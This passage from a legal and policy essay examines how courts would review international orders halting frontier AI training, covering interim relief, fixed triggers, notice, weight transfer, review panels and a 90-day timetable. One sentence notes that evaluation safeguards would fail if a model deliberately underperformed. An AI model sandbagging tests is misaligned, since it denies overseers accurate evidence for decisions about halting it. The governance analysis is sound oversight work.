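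The opposing case rests largely on the differences between AI and terrorism. A developer could often respond to evidence about its own model better than the authority could, and a hearing would give the authority information it lacked. Judges would also have difficulty justifying deference to a new international body with no track record. Its measurements could vary by a factor of more than twenty, as METR's did, and it would look more political than scientific if two governments could overrule it.

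Both arguments are sound, but they concern different parts of the decision. Courts would probably defer on how dangerous a capability is and how much risk to tolerate. They would have less reason to defer on whether the law allowed the halt, whether the developer had a chance to respond, and whether the stated trigger had been reached. Anthropic's loss shows that a challenge can fail even on these points when a statute is broad and the government invokes an emergency.

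### Why interim relief may decide the case

A developer with a good case could still lose what mattered to it while waiting for judgment. If the halt has provisional effect, it applies until the court rules. Nearly seven months passed between Anthropic's designation and the D.C. Circuit's decision. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, so a halt that bound only American developers could erase that lead before a court found it unlawful.

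The authority has an equally strong reason to fear delay. If a judge suspends the halt and the developer finishes its run, the dangerous model will exist, and a later ruling for the authority cannot undo that. Scher and colleagues argue that limits have to come before training because once a model that can cause catastrophic harm exists, governments also have to control its use, which requires more intrusive measures.

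In the EU, financial loss usually doesn't count as the irreparable harm needed for interim relief unless it threatens the company's survival or its position in the market. A developer that had borrowed heavily to rent chips might meet that test. It would then have to persuade the judges that its interest outweighed the public's. Amazon failed at this step after winning a temporary suspension of its duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its site. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. He accepted that the company would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but held that the public interest in applying the law without years of delay outweighed it. The public interest in preventing a catastrophe is stronger than the interest in an advertising database, so a developer challenging a halt would have little chance.

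American courts use a similar test. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on naval sonar training that a lower court had imposed to protect whales. It held that the Navy's need to train outweighed the harm to the whales, even if that harm was irreparable. British judges are also slow to suspend a measure that appears lawful. In each country a developer's best chance would be a clear legal defect, such as a halt order with no statute behind it, because then the judge would not have to weigh the danger.

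The terms of the halt would also affect whether a judge suspends it during the challenge. If the developer can save the half-trained model and continue from the same point later, much of its loss is delay. An order to delete the model would be far harder to reverse, so a judge might suspend that part and leave the rest in force. The claim of irreparable harm would be weaker if the halt also applied to rivals, and stronger if it applied to one company, because rivals could then gain ground while that company was stopped.

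Since judges would seldom lift a halt, a developer should probably focus on getting an early hearing. RT France failed to get its ban suspended in March 2022, but the General Court fast-tracked the case and ruled in under five months. The US Supreme Court decided the steel case less than two months after Truman seized the mills.

Damages awarded later would be poor compensation for a wrongful halt. EU institutions pay damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law. Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian engineering company that the EU had wrongly put on a sanctions list, claimed for lost contracts and harm to its reputation. It received €50,000, all for the reputational harm.

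## Which procedural safeguards would help a halt finding withstand review?

A judge reviewing an order to stop AI training would examine what the national authority did, because the order implements an international finding that the court usually cannot review. International safeguards still matter because they determine what the authority can show the judge. No international body has yet issued a halt finding, so these safeguards come from rulings on subjects such as frozen assets, coal mines and broadcasting, and how well they fit AI is partly guesswork.

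The safeguards proposed for UN sanctions are a starting point. Biersteker and van den Herik want the body that puts people on a sanctions list to have precise criteria and a clear standard of evidence, to give reasons and notice, to be reachable by the people it lists, and to reassess its decisions periodically. A separate reviewer should then give the person a fair hearing, check the facts and make a binding decision. A halt would also need exemptions, a rule on compensation and a domestic statute.

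### A trigger fixed in advance

The agreement should settle the tests, the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating and the margin of error before a run begins. If a body chose its scoring rule after seeing the results, as could happen with METR's three estimates for one model, the developer could complain that it had no fair notice. In 2012 the US Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two television networks for lack of fair notice, because the Federal Communications Commission had adopted its stricter policy on brief swearing and nudity only after the programmes aired.

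Even a fixed test may be poor evidence. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that small changes to a prompt can significantly alter a model's score, and that Britain's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting from the evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help, and working back to practical tests. A full trial would be hard to attack in court, but it would probably take too long to justify an urgent halt.

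Legislators could instead put the burden of proof on developers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), in which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil draft a treaty, proposes that companies provide affirmative evidence of safety. EU courts accept a similar arrangement for pesticides. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further and presumes that anyone who trains beyond its limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. That presumption may be acceptable as a definition of what is forbidden, but a court would be unlikely to let prosecutors use it to prove criminal intent.

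A limit on computation is easier to apply, but the thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues survey range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Judges don't expect a numerical limit to be the only reasonable one, but the drafters should record why they chose it. The limit will also need updating as algorithms improve. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's director-general can change a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. That emergency power is sensible, but other changes should apply only to runs that have not started.

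Publishing the method makes it easier to train a model to pass the test. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into satisfying whatever condition would relax the limits, regardless of its purpose. The body could publish its scoring rules but keep the questions secret. It could also deposit a sealed copy of the questions with a third party beforehand, to prove that it did not tailor them to one company. These measures would not help if a model deliberately underperformed.

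### Reasons and a national file

Under the 2013 Kadi test, one substantiated reason is enough to uphold a measure. A halt finding should therefore give separate reasons that could each justify the halt, such as a test result and a breach of the computation limit. Each reason should identify the model, the evidence and the uncertainty, and the finding should explain why a smaller run or closer monitoring would not be enough. This takes little time if the body has done its work properly. A detailed public statement could show others how to reach the same capability, so the body may need to give the developer a full version and publish a shorter one.

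The national authority needs the evidence in its own file because it will be the defendant. The Commission had only a UN summary when it lost Kadi's case, while the US Treasury won with a record of more than 2,800 pages. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give countries similarly unequal access to evidence. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, but when it evaluates a model, officials from other parties "may" learn which tests it ran and "may" receive a summary. A French or British authority could therefore have to stop a company with little more evidence than the Commission had in 2008.

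A better rule would start a state's duty to enforce a finding only when the supporting file arrives. The state's AI institute could then repeat a sample of the tests, ideally on the developer's premises so that no copy of the model leaves them. This would take perhaps a week and give more people access to sensitive material. If the results differed, the national authority would have to ask the international body to reconsider, and might breach the agreement by refusing to act in the meantime.

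Some evidence might never reach the file. Scher and colleagues point out that intelligence-sharing arrangements commonly forbid the recipient to pass information on, possibly even to oversight bodies, without the supplying agency's consent. A finding that relied on an intercepted message could then fail in court. Intelligence is better used to decide where to inspect, so that the finding itself can depend on tests and computer logs that others can check.

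The developer should receive the results, scoring rules and transcripts of tests on its own model. Under *Ralls*, American law requires disclosure of at least the unclassified evidence. If evidence is closed, such as test questions or a comparison with a rival's model, the European rulings require that the developer at least learn the essence of the case against it. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a procedure for detaining foreigners on secret evidence because nobody represented the detainee's interests in the closed proceedings. Parliament then created special advocates to do so. An AI case would need an advocate with an independent technical expert, since few lawyers could find a mistake in a test log. But neither the advocate nor the expert could ask the developer about secret details, even ones it might easily explain.

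### Does notice have to come first?

The 2008 judgment allowed the EU to freeze Kadi's money before hearing him because a warning would have let him move it. US courts also consider whether property could be moved before a hearing. In 1974 the Supreme Court allowed Puerto Rico to seize a yacht without warning its owner after police found marijuana on board, partly because the yacht could have been taken elsewhere. In 1993 it held by five votes to four that the government should have given James Good notice and a hearing before seizing his house over a drug offence, since the house could not be moved and milder orders could have prevented its sale or destruction.

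AI training involves both kinds of property. A data centre is like the house. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, are more like the yacht. A trillion weights of two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection could send abroad in under half an hour. Sending the other data needed to resume training would take longer, but probably hours rather than weeks.

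Continuing the run elsewhere is harder, because the developer would need comparable computing power outside the agreement. According to Finke, the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. Renting existing capacity would be quicker if any were free. The developer could also try to finish at home before the order arrived, but that is a serious danger only if the run is nearly complete or the model is already dangerous.

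The authority can therefore easily justify an order, issued without notice, not to copy or move the weights. Whether it can justify halting training without notice depends on the state of the run. If training has not started, the authority can hear the developer first and lose nothing. If months of training remain, a few days' notice will seldom matter, particularly if inspectors on site can see whether the developer speeds up. Near the end of a run, or when tests have already found a dangerous ability, the authority should be able to stop training at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

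The Supreme Court accepted that sequence for coal mines in 1981. A federal statute let inspectors shut a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. The order lapsed after 30 days unless they held a hearing at or near the mine. The Court upheld the scheme because the danger justified acting first, the criteria were specific and review followed quickly. A halt statute could copy all of this, though an AI body would be predicting what a model might do rather than observing a visible hazard such as a dangerous slope.

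An urgent case could therefore begin with a standstill of about ten days. The developer would save the model, stop training and keep the weights where they are, so that it could later resume from the same point. If it rented 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, the standstill would still waste $6 million a day, or $60 million in total. That is a large loss if the finding is mistaken, but a small one compared with losing the whole project.

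The halt should also remain provisionally in force during any appeal, because a later ruling cannot undo a completed training run. This is reasonable only if the appeal is quick, since otherwise the authority could effectively prevail through delay alone.

### A reviewer with the power to decide

In both the 2008 and 2013 rulings, European judges objected that nobody at the UN could give a listed person the equivalent of a judgment. An AI agreement could avoid that fault by creating a small panel of judges and technical experts, independent of the body that made the finding. The panel would need access to the whole file, a deadline and the power to annul the finding from the day it was made. A power to recommend would be weaker, even if governments always followed the recommendations, as they have so far when the Ombudsperson has recommended delisting.

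Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a paused run can resume when the technical body considers it safe, but the United States and China can each veto that body's decisions. Either government could apparently keep a company from the other country halted indefinitely by vetoing its restart. The UN largely solved a similar problem on the Al-Qaida list when it stopped single committee members from blocking a delisting that the Ombudsperson recommended.

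A few proposals for international AI bodies provide for adjudication, though mostly in outline. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) suggests a specialised agency with its own adjudication body and a hierarchy of commissions, the lowest of which could be national. Enforcement against companies would mainly go through national or EU legal systems, and disputes would reach the international level when a state was suspected of breaching the convention. Lower bodies could refer new questions upward, much as national courts refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. This arrangement would suit halts well, because courts in different countries could get the same interpretation of the trigger and still rule on their own governments' orders.

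The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, includes an adjudication mechanism among the institutions a protocol could set up. The mechanism would help a developer only if companies, and not just governments, could use it. Scholefield and colleagues propose giving an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. A network is useful in practice because an institute that did not run the original tests could repeat them for the panel.

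Even a good panel would not replace courts in Europe. The EU Court of Justice has refused to treat sports arbitration awards as final without review by a member state court, and it would probably treat an AI panel's findings the same way. But in 2019 it accepted an investment tribunal under a trade agreement with Canada, partly because the tribunal could not annul EU measures or give binding interpretations of EU law. An AI panel should therefore rule only on the international finding and leave the domestic order to the courts. Those courts might then examine the science less closely, though no ruling guarantees that they would.

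### Expiry, exemptions and compensation

A halt finding should expire after a fixed period unless the body renews it on fresh evidence. In Kadi's case, an appointment made in 1992 was too old to justify a freeze in 2008, and test results for AI models go out of date much faster. Biersteker and van den Herik find no periodic review in any of the UN procedures they compare. This slightly understates current practice, because the Al-Qaida committee re-examines entries it has not reviewed for three years, but no entry expires automatically.

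Expiry dates have drawbacks. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse can use the time to prepare a burst of new work, and that lobbyists can organise around the end date. Finke is writing about a general limit on computation, but a developer under a 90-day halt could also buy chips and improve its algorithms. The body should therefore decide before the last day whether to renew the halt, using the same published method. If it cannot repeat the tests because the model is no longer training, it could test the saved version with newer techniques.

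Exemptions make a measure easier to defend as proportionate. The EU judges took account of Kadi's access to money for basic expenses, and Switzerland lost Nada's case partly because it had not tried to adapt the travel ban to his situation. A halted developer should be able to keep selling its existing models, fix security flaws and study the saved model. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. But it counts fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, as training, so even an attempt to make the halted model safer might need permission. An official would have to judge whether such work also made the model more capable.

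The order should also state what remains lawful. Biersteker and van den Herik report that in Guinea-Bissau, people could not run for office because they were under UN sanctions, although the sanctions did not require this. They add that private firms may treat someone as a risk long after delisting. Lenders, insurers and data centres might do the same to a developer whose halt had ended, so the authority should publicise the end of a halt as prominently as its beginning.

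A government that wanted to avoid paying compensation for halts could keep them short and let developers ask for early release. In 1982 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine for the owners of two Stockholm properties that the city had marked for possible expropriation. One owner had lived with the threat for 23 years and the other for eight, and both also faced long bans on building. The court held that the burden could have been legitimate only if the owners had been able to seek a shorter period or claim compensation.

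A modest scheme could pay for idle chips and wages only when the panel annulled a finding. If payments came from the body's ordinary budget, its officials might hesitate to order a necessary halt, so a separate fund would be safer. Money would not restore a lost lead over rivals. The government could also defend an uncompensated halt by pointing to its duties to everyone else. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law obliges states to address the existential threat from AI, which gives them a legal justification if a restriction on its development is challenged under international law. This argument seems more useful for defending a halt in general than a finding based on a faulty test.

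### Could a statute keep the courts out?

British and American courts have both refused to let governments rely on international obligations alone, so a halt order also needs a domestic statute. This is the one safeguard a government cannot improvise after issuing the order, because a statute takes time to pass. A later legislature can repeal it, and lawmakers could be tempted to add a clause making halt orders final and barring every court from reviewing them.

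In the EU that would almost certainly fail, because the 2008 Kadi judgment ranked fundamental rights above ordinary legislation. The European Court of Human Rights would probably object too, since it ruled against Switzerland for refusing to examine Al-Dulimi's listing.

British courts cannot strike down a clause that bars judicial review, but they read it narrowly. One statute provided that no court could question the decisions of the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence services, including decisions about its own jurisdiction. In 2019 the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the High Court could still review the tribunal's errors of law. In 2022 Parliament used more explicit words to shield certain decisions of another tribunal, and judges have applied them. A clearly drafted clause might therefore succeed in Britain, particularly if a proper tribunal had already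 heard the case. The clause would be harder to defend if the only hearing was before an international body.

A better model is the US Emergency Price Control Act of 1942, which gave one special court exclusive power to decide whether price limits were valid. Sellers had 60 days to object to the administrator before going to that court, and no court could suspend a limit in the meantime. Albert Yakus, a meat wholesaler, missed the deadline and tried to challenge the limits at his criminal trial. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement six to three because he had had a reasonable opportunity to object. Congress could probably do the same for halt orders, sending all challenges to one court under a short deadline. A complete bar on judicial review would be much riskier, because *Ralls* suggests that judges would look for a way to hear a due process claim.

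Barring the courts would also give an authority less reason to check the scoring carefully before it acts, because it would not expect to explain its finding to a judge.

### From day 0 to day 90

The timetable below illustrates an urgent halt of a training run in progress. The dates are invented.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The international body issues its finding and sends the file to the national authority. The authority orders a ten-day standstill. From now on the developer can ask a court for interim relief. |
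| 2 | The developer receives the reasons, scoring rules and test transcripts. A special advocate receives any closed evidence. |
| 7 | The developer replies and can offer milder limits. The national AI institute reports on its own sample of the tests. |
| 10 | The authority either lifts the standstill or issues a halt order that answers the developer's reply. If it does neither, the standstill lapses. |
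| 15 | The time for appealing to the international panel ends. |
| 35 | A laboratory that had no part in the original tests gives the panel its results. |
| 45 | The panel confirms, narrows or annuls the finding. It can extend this deadline once, by ten days. |
| 75 | The national court aims to rule on the halt order. |
| 80 | The body publishes its reassessment and says whether it will renew the finding. |
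| 90 | The halt expires unless the body has renewed its finding and the authority has issued a new order. |

Where notice can safely come first, the authority would make its disclosure and receive the reply before issuing the order. It would let training continue until it decided, but would prohibit moving the weights.

The date for the court's ruling is optimistic, since even the fast-tracked RT France case took nearly five months. If the court missed that date, the panel's ruling would be the only full review before the halt expired. The five days for a reply are also shorter than the ten working days that the EU's AI Act normally allows. The authority could offer more time, but the developer's chips would stay idle while the developer wrote its reply.

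### Would developers use the process to stall?

A developer gains from delay only while it can keep training. Once a standstill is in force, every week costs it money, and the authority has less reason to hurry. Al-Ghabra waited four years for the Commission to review his asset freeze. Deadlines should therefore be at least as strict for the authority as for the developer, and missing one should have consequences.

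The objection is stronger when notice comes before the halt, or when a company has many entities that can each sue in a different country. A single court, one appeal and a cut-off date for evidence would limit the problem, though new test results should still be admissible. Legal challenges could also take up the time of the few experts able to run the tests, and the same experts would be needed to find the next dangerous model.

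A quick procedure could also make governments less likely to use force. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows a party to sabotage or even bomb AI facilities as a last resort against a project that it credibly believes is aimed at superintelligence. A government must acknowledge another's concern about its compliance within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before using force. Waiting would be harder if a company's appeal left training running for months, which is another argument for giving a halt provisional effect during the appeal.

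### Can rival states judge each other's companies?

If Chinese officials helped make a finding that stopped an American company, or the reverse, the company would say that its judges gained from its failure. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar complaint in 1973. Alabama's optometry board, made up entirely of independent optometrists, was trying to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for companies, nearly half of all those in the state. The justices agreed that the board members' possible financial gain disqualified them from hearing the case. The precedent does not apply directly to governments, because the board members were private competitors, but officials whose country leads or trails in AI could have a comparable interest.

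European law can tolerate a decision-maker that is not impartial if an independent court can correct its decisions. In 2001 the House of Lords allowed a British minister to decide planning appeals although he also set planning policy, because the High Court could review the legality of his decisions. A halt finding by a political council might survive on the same basis. However, the court would have to do most of the checking, and a judge who suspected a political motive would probably trust the council's science less.

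Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could use their vetoes to protect their own companies from a pause order, but other countries could not. The director-general would serve a four-year term, but the Executive Council could recall him or refuse to renew it. He needs more job security than this, because doing the job properly would mean disappointing one of the two governments.

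Other drafts spread the power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency whose executive council is elected by a conference of all the parties (Article III). This would give smaller states a voice, but voting by governments does not make a technical judgement impartial, and the two leading AI powers might refuse to join a body they could not control.

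China proposed a global AI organisation in July 2025. An article on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog recommends a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. Governments would run it with the participation of experts and civil society. In July 2026 China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported that an agreement had been reached. Nothing known about the organisation suggests that it can order a halt or hear a company's appeal.

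The most useful safeguards would protect the evidence and the panel from bias. Testers could score models without knowing who built them, and apply the same tests to comparable models in every member state. World Trade Organization rules keep citizens of the disputing countries off dispute panels unless the parties agree otherwise, and an AI panel could likewise exclude citizens of the developer's home country and of that country's main rival. This would leave the panel with less expertise, because many of the people who understand the most capable models are American or Chinese. They could still give evidence and answer the developer's questions without having a vote.
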